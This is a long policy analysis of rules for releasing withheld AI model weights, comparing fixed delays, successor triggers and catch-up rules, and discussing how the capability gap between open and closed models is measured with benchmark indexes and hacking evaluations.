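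Project Zero's exceptions to its disclosure deadlines are a useful guide to what should be able to postpone a scheduled release. On January 11, 2015, Google published flaws in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft's planned patch, as eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports, and it treated Apple similarly less than two weeks later. The next month Google introduced a 14-day extension, only for vendors that commit to shipping a fix within that time. Its policy page lists every longer extension it has granted, ten in 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws. The deadline shrinks to seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

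An AI developer could copy this quite closely, giving defenders a short extension if they have a patch on the way and publicly listing any longer extensions. A clause that lets the developer postpone "for safety reasons" would make the rule almost meaningless. But the developer still needs some power to stop the release, in case it learns of serious misuse the day before the deadline.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). A developer could publish equivalent details for a withheld model within a week of first giving outsiders access.

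### The same delay buys a different margin each year

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

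If the horizon doubles every D months, the best models d months from now will handle tasks 2^(d/D) times as long as today's best models can. If a developer withholds the weights of a model for d months, and that model was the best at launch, the frontier will be ahead of it by this factor when the weights come out. The table compares the November estimate with a doubling time of seven months, roughly the pace before 2024.

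| Delay | Margin if horizons double every 3.6 months | Margin if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 90 days | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Six months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| One year | 10 | 3.3 |

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which corresponds to a factor of 1.1, a very small margin. At the old pace, a one-year delay gave a factor of 3.3. At the new pace, a delay of just over six months would give the same factor, and after a full year the released model's horizon would be a tenth of the frontier's. Keeping the one-year delay would put defenders with access to the newest hosted models further ahead, but everyone waiting for the weights would get a much more dated model.

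Setting the delay in advance requires guessing how fast AI will progress. The forum post *METR time horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, METR's estimate showed no slowdown and still worked out at tenfold a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR also estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. If the pace of the whole field doubled, the margin from a given delay would be squared, so a six-month delay would give a factor of 10 instead of the current 3.2.

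Even the estimate of the current pace depends on the data and the method. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) fits a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models to an earlier set of METR's results, which would make a year's margin a factor of about 4.5. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) adds the uncertainty about how long people take on each task. It finds that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months would put a year's margin somewhere between 8 and 13.

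The difficulty of a tenfold increase in time horizon depends on the starting point, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are nearly as easy for AI as tasks that take them two. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This matters mostly for comparisons with earlier years, because the leading models of 2026 have horizons of many hours, where the relation between task length and difficulty is steadier. A time horizon on software tasks is also at best a rough guide to how much a model would help someone make a pathogen.

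### Keeping the date without opening the model

A developer can publish something on the promised day and still withhold most of what people expected. Google DeepMind did this openly through the AlphaFold 3 licence. A developer could do it less openly by publishing a weaker variant, such as a smaller model or an earlier version, under nearly the same name.

*Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg said on August 10, 2026, that Meta would open the weights of its latest model, Muse Spark 1.2. In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, three days after launching a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. It is unclear from the name alone whether Muse Spark Open is the model Zuckerberg promised or a version prepared for release.

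A weaker variant can be the right choice if the developer has removed dangerous abilities from it, but the developer should say so when it makes the promise. The promise should also specify whether the developer will publish the final model or the base model, which is the network before it is trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most people would find a base model less useful, but a capable attacker might prefer it because it has most of the same knowledge and no trained refusals to remove. A promise to make a model "open source" does not specify any of these details. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

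Mozilla's chart of the ten highest-scoring models on September 1, 2026 uses three categories: open weights, closed, and "Weights promised, not shipped". If a developer promises to release weights but gives no date, its model can stay in the last category for years without the developer breaking that promise. Sunil's report of Zuckerberg's announcement gives no release date. If Meta had set one, anyone could have checked whether the company met it.

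### What a date leaves out

An outsider can check whether a developer has kept to a fixed delay with only a launch date, a licence and a working download link, without running benchmarks, reading the developer's logs or trusting an auditor. Hospitals and researchers can plan around the date. A fixed date also takes the decision away from people who may be earning money from the delay. For a company with a history of vague promises, a fixed date could be more valuable than a cleverer rule that only the company can apply.

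A rule that gives every model six months treats a model that writes good poetry the same as one that finds flaws in every major operating system. It also ignores what attackers can already download. For each open release, Raschka counts the days since a closed model first reached the same combined benchmark score. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and, for two models from the Chinese company Moonshot, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Under a 90-day rule, the weights of a closed model at R1's level would have been opened 40 days before R1 was released. Those of a closed model at K3.1 Pro's level would have been opened 26 days after K3.1 Pro was released, when waiting no longer kept that level of general ability from anyone.

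Releasing weights too early is a worse mistake than releasing them too late, so a developer that uses one delay for all its models should set it for the most dangerous one. The others then come out later than they need to. The developer could instead test what each model can do and announce a separate release date for its weights at launch. Outsiders could just as easily check whether the developer kept to that date, but the developer would have to predict how fast its rivals will move. Anthropic made such a prediction for Mythos Preview, and an open model caught up sooner than the low end of its estimate.

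## Successor triggers: opening the old model when the new one is out

Under a successor rule, a developer opens a model's weights when a stronger model is out rather than on a set date, so it doesn't have to guess how fast its rivals will move. Elon Musk gave the best-known version of the rule in February 2025, when his company xAI launched Grok 3. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk unveils xAI’s Grok 3*, Musk said xAI's general approach was to open the last version "when the next version is fully out". He said xAI would open Grok 2 once Grok 3 was "mature and stable", probably within a few months.

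### Whose next model counts

Under Musk's rule, a developer opens the old weights when it releases its next model, so the developer controls the timing. In a second version, the trigger is the developer's next model in the same size class, because a new large model doesn't replace a small one that customers chose for its speed and price. In a third version, the trigger is any stronger model on the market, whoever made it.

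Companies and universities already make similar judgements when they retire old models. UT Dallas' *CometAI Deprecated Model List* recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 as the successor to Claude Haiku 3, an older small model from Anthropic. When xAI stopped selling its coding model Grok Code Fast 1, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026) suggested switching to a small model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

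Outsiders would struggle to apply the same-size version because many developers keep their models' sizes secret. xAI has not disclosed the number of parameters in Grok 3, Grok 4 or Grok 4.5, according to an unofficial wiki page, systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)* (2026). Outsiders would have to judge a model's class by its name or price, both of which the developer sets.

The any-model version has a worse problem, because only the developer of the world's best model would ever have to wait. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an index of nine benchmarks when it came out on August 12, 2026, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Since Fable 5 was already on sale, xAI (by then renamed SpaceXAI) would have had to publish the weights of Grok 4.6 on its first day. But Fable 5 was a closed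 model, so for most attackers it was no substitute for those weights. A rule that counted only stronger models with open weights would be a catch-up rule.

### What xAI did

xAI has launched many versions of Grok, and the table shows the first four main ones. Most of the dates come from systems-analysis.ru.

| Model | First hosted launch | Next numbered version | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
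| Grok 1 | November 3, 2023 | Grok 1.5, March 28, 2024 | March 17, 2024 |
| Grok 2 | August 13, 2024 | Grok 3, February 17, 2025 | August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | Grok 4, July 9, 2025 | No confirmed release by December 2026 |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Grok 4.1, November 17, 2025 | No confirmed release by December 2026 |

TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) cites Grok 1 as an example of xAI opening a model once a newer one has stabilised. The dates don't support this, since xAI published the Grok 1 weights 11 days before it released Grok 1.5. It published the weights under a permissive open-source licence, six days after Musk announced the plan.

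Grok 2 is the only model that xAI has opened after launching a successor. xAI released the weights on the weekend of August 23, 2025, just over a year after launching Grok 2, six months after Grok 3 and six weeks after Grok 4. Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and "our best model last year", but xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, uses the older name. Competition may have influenced the timing as much as Grok 3's maturity did. OpenAI had published two open-weight models earlier that month, and Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, quotes a Chinese technology executive as saying that China's open models were putting pressure on American companies to follow.

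The licence was much more restrictive than the one for Grok 1. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that research and non-commercial use are free, that commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and that nobody may use Grok 2 to develop or train other large AI models. The licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, also makes the permission "revocable", so xAI could withdraw the right to use the model, though it couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) lists no base model weights, training code or training data.

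BetaNews' *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* (2025) reports that in the same post, Musk promised to open Grok 3 "in about 6 months". Grok 4 had already been on sale for six weeks, so under the February rule Grok 3 was arguably due, or would be as soon as Grok 4 was stable. Musk had in effect replaced the successor trigger with a fixed delay. On February 8, 2026, about two weeks before the six months ran out, someone asked on X whether xAI would open Grok 3, and Musk answered "Yes".

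xAI missed the date. It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*, which appeared after July 15, 2026, found no sign of Grok 3 on Hugging Face months after the deadline. It calls Musk's record on such promises mixed, because xAI did publish and later update the code that ranks posts on X. There was still no confirmed release of the Grok 3 weights in early December.

By then xAI had retired Grok 4. The company's *Migration Guides* announced that on May 15, 2026, it would remove both Grok 3 and Grok 4 from its programming interface, the service that other companies' software connects to, and send requests for either one to Grok 4.3. However strictly one reads "fully out", Grok 4 must have met the condition before xAI retired it. But people could say plainly that xAI had broken a promise because it had missed a date. Without that date, the company could have kept saying that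 Grok 4 was not yet mature.

### Making "out" and "stronger" testable

Launching a model often takes weeks. xAI presented Grok 3 on February 17, 2025, and gave paying subscribers on X access that week, but software companies couldn't build on it until April 3. The Chinese business site TMTPost's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型* reports that Grok 4.5 was in testing inside SpaceX and Tesla by June 28, 2026. It went on general sale on July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

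A model could reasonably count as out from the first day that any customer can buy access without the developer selecting them. Anyone can check this by trying to sign up. But a developer could then sell its best model only to selected customers for years without having to open the previous one. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would not have counted as out, because the public couldn't use it. A rule could close this gap by also counting a limited launch once it has lasted, say, 90 days.

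Which model is "stronger" depends on the test. When SpaceXAI compared its model with Fable 5 on nine further benchmarks, its model won on three, so either company could have called its own model stronger by choosing which benchmarks to cite. The developer should name the index before it launches the old model, preferably one that somebody else runs.

Another option is to open the old model once the developer redirects requests for it to a new one. By redirecting them, the developer declares the new model good enough to replace the old one, and the notice is public and dated. A developer is unlikely to fake this, because its customers would have to use the replacement. By this test, Grok 3 had a successor by May 15, 2026, 15 months after its launch. Grok 4 had launched long before then, and Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* describes it as performing better than "its predecessor, Grok 3".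 Retirement therefore works better as a latest date for opening the weights than as the main trigger, and it fails if the developer never retires its models.

### Ways to delay or hurry the trigger

A developer that wants to keep its old weights closed can avoid calling any new model a successor. It chooses the version numbers and can change them late. According to systems-analysis.ru, xAI provisionally called a model Grok 3.5 before releasing it as Grok 4. Later version numbers rose in small steps, and *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 was the version on sale in late September 2026. If only whole numbers counted, Grok 4 would still have had no successor after 14 months, even though xAI had retired it in May. There is no evidence that xAI chose its numbers for this reason, but a company bound by a successor rule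 could do so deliberately. It could also give the new model a different family name, as Meta did when it launched Muse Wonder alongside its Muse Spark models.

Other developers may want to publish sooner than the rule is meant to allow. Suppose a company is losing customers to competitors with open models, but its safety policy lets it open only models it has replaced. It could train its current model for another week, sell the result under a new version number and publish the original. Requiring the successor to score better than the original by a minimum margin would prevent this.

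Requiring a successor to beat the earlier model by a set margin could help a developer delay opening the weights. If each new model must score five points higher than the last, the developer can release a series of updates that each add three. The rule should therefore compare every new model with the one whose weights are due to be opened, not with the versions in between. The second update would then be six points ahead and would trigger the opening of the weights.

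### Faster releases shorten the wait

The length of the delay depends on how often the developer releases models, which may not match how long protection is needed. Grok 2 was xAI's newest main model for 188 days and Grok 3 for 142, but Grok 4.5 was the newest for only 35 days and Grok 4.6 for 40. Musk had said in June 2026 that the company would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year.

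If xAI had opened each model on the day its successor came out, the release lag would have fallen from about six months to about five weeks. With the baseline rates in Commey's formula, defenders have a 60% chance of succeeding in a 188-day window and a 20% chance in a 35-day window. xAI's decision to ship more often would have shortened the window, even if nobody there had decided to give defenders less time.

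The best safety argument for a successor rule is that the developer's hosted customers always have a better model than the one an attacker can download. Faster releases also weaken this argument, because each new model has less time to pull ahead of the last. Landolt and colleagues found that a lead of one generation helps the defender, but the two models in their game, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, were far apart in ability. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task the best models can handle grows about 3.3-fold in 188 days but only 1.25-fold in 35.

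A developer could set a minimum period and open the old model when a successor is out or after six months, whichever comes later. If it released a new model every month, though, the six months would always come later, and the rule would become a fixed delay.

### A successor is not evidence of safety

The launch of Grok 4.6 gave its developer a newer product to sell, but it did not change what Grok 4.5 could do. If an old model can find flaws that no open model can find, publishing it gives attackers that ability whether or not a better model is on sale. The successor matters to attackers only if they can use it for the same purpose, and its developer may have given it stronger filters because it is more capable.

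The rule can also keep a harmless model closed. If a company runs out of money or leaves the business, it will never launch a successor, and its last model stays closed even after open models have far surpassed it. A successor rule therefore needs a clause like the one in KDE's contracts for Qt, so that someone else can publish the weights if the developer stops releasing models.

### Does it give companies a reason to publish?

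Supporters of the rule can reply that a safer rule is useless if no company will adopt it. A developer earns most from its newest model, so it loses relatively little by opening the previous one, and it may gain goodwill and outside developers who know its technology. The makers of Ghostscript similarly released old versions of their software while still selling the current one. Researchers and organisations that need to run a model on their own machines are better off with a late release, even if its timing is poorly matched to the risk, than with none.

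This is a good argument for why a company might make the promise, but Grok 3 shows that it does little to make the company keep it. Two months after xAI retired Grok 3 from its programming interface, the weights were still unpublished, though the company could hardly have been protecting much revenue there. xAI may have worried that the weights would reveal methods it still used, or it may have given the task a low priority. A successor makes withholding the old model less profitable, but fewer people want the old model by then, so the company also gains less from publishing it.

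The response to Grok 2 suggests that a company can gain little from opening an old model. Its page on Hugging Face showed 7,813 downloads in a month, compared with more than three million for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and none of the hosting companies that work with the site offered it. The model's age was only one reason for the low interest. The files also take up about 500 gigabytes and need eight large graphics processors to run, and the licence deters companies that want to build their own models. A company that expects so little interest has no strong commercial reason to publish on time.

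## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

Unlike a fixed delay or a successor trigger, the catch-up rule depends on what attackers can already download, so a developer that follows it needs to know how far open models trail closed ones. This open-closed gap, usually given in months, is the time since the best closed models first reached the level of today's best open models. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to ten, because people start counting at different moments, disagree about what counts as a match and use different tests.

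### Counting the days

Suppose a developer publishes an open model's weights on day D, and the model scores S on some test. Let T be the first day on which any closed model scored at least S. The formula that yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses is

gap = D − T

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. On the index that Raschka uses, the model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on September 1.

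The 64 days measure how quickly Moonshot caught up, but one can also count the gap up to today, which shows how dated the best downloadable model has become. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached its level. This gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops.

A developer with a withheld model usually wants to know when open models will match today's closed frontier. On December 3 the top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points above K3.1 Pro. Nobody can calculate the delay yet because open models haven't reached 368, but Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate. The top closed score rose by at most 45 points in the 177 days before December 3. If open models improve at that pace, they will need at least another four months to gain 31 points.

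The same problem affects charts of past gaps. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek matched it with R1 130 days later. A chart could show those 130 days as the gap for September 2024 or for January 2025. If it uses the closed model's date, it leaves out every recent closed model that no open model has matched yet. The latest gaps then look too short because the slow cases are missing. Raschka and yaroslavvb avoid this by using the open model's date.

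### Turning many tests into one score

A single test is a poor source for S because the best models eventually get nearly everything right, and models released years apart have often not taken the same tests. Researchers therefore use a capability index, a score that combines a model's results on many tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, much like a chess player's rating, and each benchmark has a difficulty B. Each benchmark also has a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

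expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − B)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The table applies the formula to both benchmarks for two models eight points apart.

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at C = 142 | Expected score at C = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
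| WeirdML | 0.08 | 43% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 33% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of models' benchmark scores. Two models evaluated on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models evaluated on both. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, eight points would mean tasks about three times as long.

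The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version for individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. CAISI leaves out the slope, so it treats every question as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. A model's chance of success depends only on its capability minus the question's difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 15 benchmarks for its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

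On CAISI's scale, a 400-point difference between models is a tenfold difference in their odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task 91% of the time. A model 200 points higher than the first has odds of about 3.2 to 1 and solves it 76% of the time.

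Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes two general indexes that are easy to confuse. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each get a quarter of the weight. Its Progress Index uses item response theory to make models released years apart comparable. Raschka uses the Progress Index, and yaroslavvb uses the Intelligence Index.

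### What the estimates say

| Who measured | When | What they measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average since January 2023 | 3.5 months, or 7 points |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average from January 1 to May 28, 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 at its release | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 at its release | About 6 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 64 days at release, 93 by December 3 |
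| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 175 days at release, 177 by December 3 |

Epoch AI rounded its October estimate of the lag down to three months in the headline. The 90% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the rise to four months by May may not be real.

Ergo's 177-day lag is a better measure of how far American companies' open models trail than of what an attacker could download, because K3.1 Pro, another open model, had passed Ergo's score four weeks before Amazon published Ergo's weights. A catch-up rule should count the first open model to catch up, whichever country it comes from.

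Three assessments of GLM-5.2 show how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it no more than two months behind. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found it level with GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding, but on CAISI's own software benchmark, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named.

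The definition of a match can matter just as much. Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the index for each sample. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score in its main estimate, the average gap for early 2026 would grow from four months to six.

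The looser test is reasonable because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. But an open model can pass the looser test even if it scores lower in 95% of the samples. That may be acceptable for describing the industry, but it is too generous for deciding whether to publish weights, because publishing too early is a worse mistake than publishing too late.

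Counting a slightly lower score as a match can make the gap disappear. In 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, although Llama scored about two points lower. Raschka uses another index and requires at least an equal score, and puts the same model 71 days behind.

People also disagree about whether the gap is growing. On yaroslavvb's chart, it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then shrank to between two and three and a half months. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, and R1's gap on Raschka's index was less than half of V3's. A trend line that starts with V3 will therefore tend to fall, while one that starts with R1 is much more likely to rise.

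Forecasts from such trend lines are fragile. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one index until the gap reached zero. On the predicted day, the best open model was 93 days behind. Doubleword had also averaged the gap over 18 benchmarks, and that average had stayed almost constant at just under five months.

### Private tests show a longer gap

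Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so the questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until it scores well on them. The people who run a private benchmark keep its questions secret.

In 2026, analysts compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Open models trailed by about four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. For most benchmarks, the analysts set a threshold at every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. This gave them about 110 gaps.

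The threshold method tends to give longer gaps than D − T. Suppose closed models pass 60% in January and 70% in May, and in July an open model jumps from below 60% to 70%. D − T gives two months because it uses only the open model's final score. The threshold method records a gap of six months at 60% and two months at 70%. This helps explain why even the public figure is longer than most of the gaps in Raschka's series. It doesn't explain the difference between public and private tests, because the analysts used the same method for both.

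Open developers most likely cause that difference by tuning their models more aggressively to public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 scored 75% against GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software problems, but 42% against 78% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. The tests involve different tasks, however, so tuning may not explain all of the wider gap on PortBench.

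Some of the four extra months may also come from the way people run private tests:

- To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store them. These companies sometimes run the models badly, which lowers their scores.
- Some private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and testers send the questions of the ARC-AGI tests to closed models through their developers' own services. If this raised closed models' scores, it made the gap look longer.
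- All three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning tests were private. Open models may simply be further behind in reasoning.

These problems make the exact gap measured on private tests doubtful, but it is still the better guide to a release decision, because an attacker's target is a new problem that developers could not have practised on. The analysts suspected that the gap on real work was even longer, because developers also train on the kinds of task in private tests, and the large closed companies learn more from paying customers.

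### Scores that change after the release

A model's score on an index can change even if the model doesn't. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others. In its October 2025 data, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 139.6 and Claude Opus 4 scored 138.3. In the May 2026 data the order had reversed, with the R1 update at 142.2 and Opus 4 at 143.4. One likely cause is that Epoch AI had earlier scored a model's settings separately, but by May 2026 gave each model a single score. If Opus 4's developer had published its weights in 2025 because R1 was ahead, it could not have taken them back in 2026.

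Artificial Analysis changes its Intelligence Index more openly. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions in 2026, from 4.0 in January to 5.0.1 in November. All nine tests in the November version are either additions since January or revisions of earlier tests. A promise to open a model "when an open model scores 60" would therefore mean different things in different months. A developer that ties such a promise to an index should name the version and keep a copy of the tests.

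Some researchers prefer a scale on which a model's scores stay the same when they add other models to the data. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes a framework with such a scale. The framework, called ADeLe, rates the difficulty of each question on several kinds of ability.

Tests that suit today's models can also give misleading results for older ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no single set of benchmarks can measure models from every era. On the tests in the mid-2026 Intelligence Index, models from 2023 scored so low that their order was mostly noise. The index ranked Solar Mini above Llama 2 70B and other stronger models of its time, and yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini by hand.

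Test conditions also affect the scores. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified also tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and computing budgets. CAISI tested the leading closed models with the developers' outer filters switched off. This is a fair way to estimate what an attacker could do with the weights, but the public could use only the filtered versions.

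Missing test results can make the gap look longer than it is. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few results to score some recent open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It thought these models were probably better than the best open model in its data.

### Closed models that nobody outside can use

All the estimates in the table depend on closed models that outsiders could test, but companies sometimes withhold their best models for commercial or safety reasons. Suppose a company finishes a model in March and starts selling it in June, and an open model matches it in September. Outsiders will record a gap of three months, although the company had the capability for six.

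Raschka's series leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, for example, because the public could not use it. If the series included it, the gap would start earlier for any open model that later reached a score Mythos Preview had reached first.

This makes the true gap longer than the published one, though only the companies could calculate by how much. It doesn't change when attackers can download an equivalent model. But a developer that counts from the end of training, or from first internal use, should expect to wait longer for open models to catch up than the published averages suggest.

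### From an average to one withheld model

The averages are useful for planning. For the 23 open models that set a new record on yaroslavvb's chart, the gap at release ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months. A developer that has just launched the world's best general model can be fairly confident that no open model will match it within two weeks, and that one will within a year. But an average of four months is little help in predicting whether the match will come in month three or month eight, since that depends on when a few companies, most of them Chinese, release their next models.

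It also describes only frontier models. If a developer launches a model that is already several months behind the best closed ones, open models may match it on its first day.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, and CAISI's method both rest on the assumption that one number can capture what a model can do. But the gap varies widely across skills. Doubleword found that open models' lag on coding had shrunk from 15 months to a month or two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking skills was six to seven months. A developer that withholds a model because of one dangerous skill needs to know the gap for that skill.

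Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low on a general index despite being very capable in its own field. AlphaFold 3, for example, could not take most of the tests that make up such an index. A developer that relied on one might conclude that open chatbots had overtaken a specialised biology model years ago, even if none of them could perform its tasks.

The hardware a model needs also affects who can use it as a substitute. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. An amateur with one card may therefore have to wait months longer than a criminal group that can rent a server.

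An open model that matches a closed one on an index may not be able to do the same work. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay closed companies for. Yet on Raschka's index, R1 was only five weeks further behind closed models at its release than Kimi K3 was. A developer can use the average gap to decide when to start comparing open models with its own, but it still has to compare them on the tasks that led it to withhold the weights.

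## Deciding that open models have caught up with one particular model

To apply the catch-up rule, a developer needs a test of whether open models have matched its own withheld model, not just a measure of the general gap between open and closed models. The answer can depend on which test it picks. In August 2026, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, scored 83.8%. But in October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 five points below Claude Mythos Preview, which is older than Mythos 5, on a hacking index that combines several tests. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. If Anthropic had promised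 to open Mythos 5 once an open model caught up, it could have cited CyberGym to justify releasing the weights in August, or the index to justify continuing to withhold them.

A developer can avoid this by settling the details at launch, when it doesn't yet know how its competitors will score. The table gives an example for a model withheld because of its hacking skills.

| Part of the rule | Example |
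|---|---|
| Capabilities | Writing working exploits, and attacking a company network unaided |
| Open comparators | Models whose weights anyone can download and run at a stated cost |
| Tests | Two named test sets per capability, in fixed versions, at least one of them private |
| Margin | The withheld model solves at most 10 percentage points more of the tasks |
| Number of matches | Two open models from different developers |
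| Duration | Both matches still stand after 90 days |

### Why overall parity is not enough

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately from general ability. Its July 2026 comparison tested hacking with 70 short tasks. A technical person without security training could typically do 18 of them, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 suit practitioners and eight need an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

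AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks to test on, and because a model with the hacking skill may still stall through poor long-range planning.

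Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's hacking index combined about 15 benchmarks in June 2026, according to jc-aiwiki's summary. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models scored 171. They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI counted the lag up to October, whereas AISI counted up to each open model's release, so the longer lag doesn't mean that open models had fallen further behind since July. GLM-5.3 was released only five to six months after GPT-5.4.

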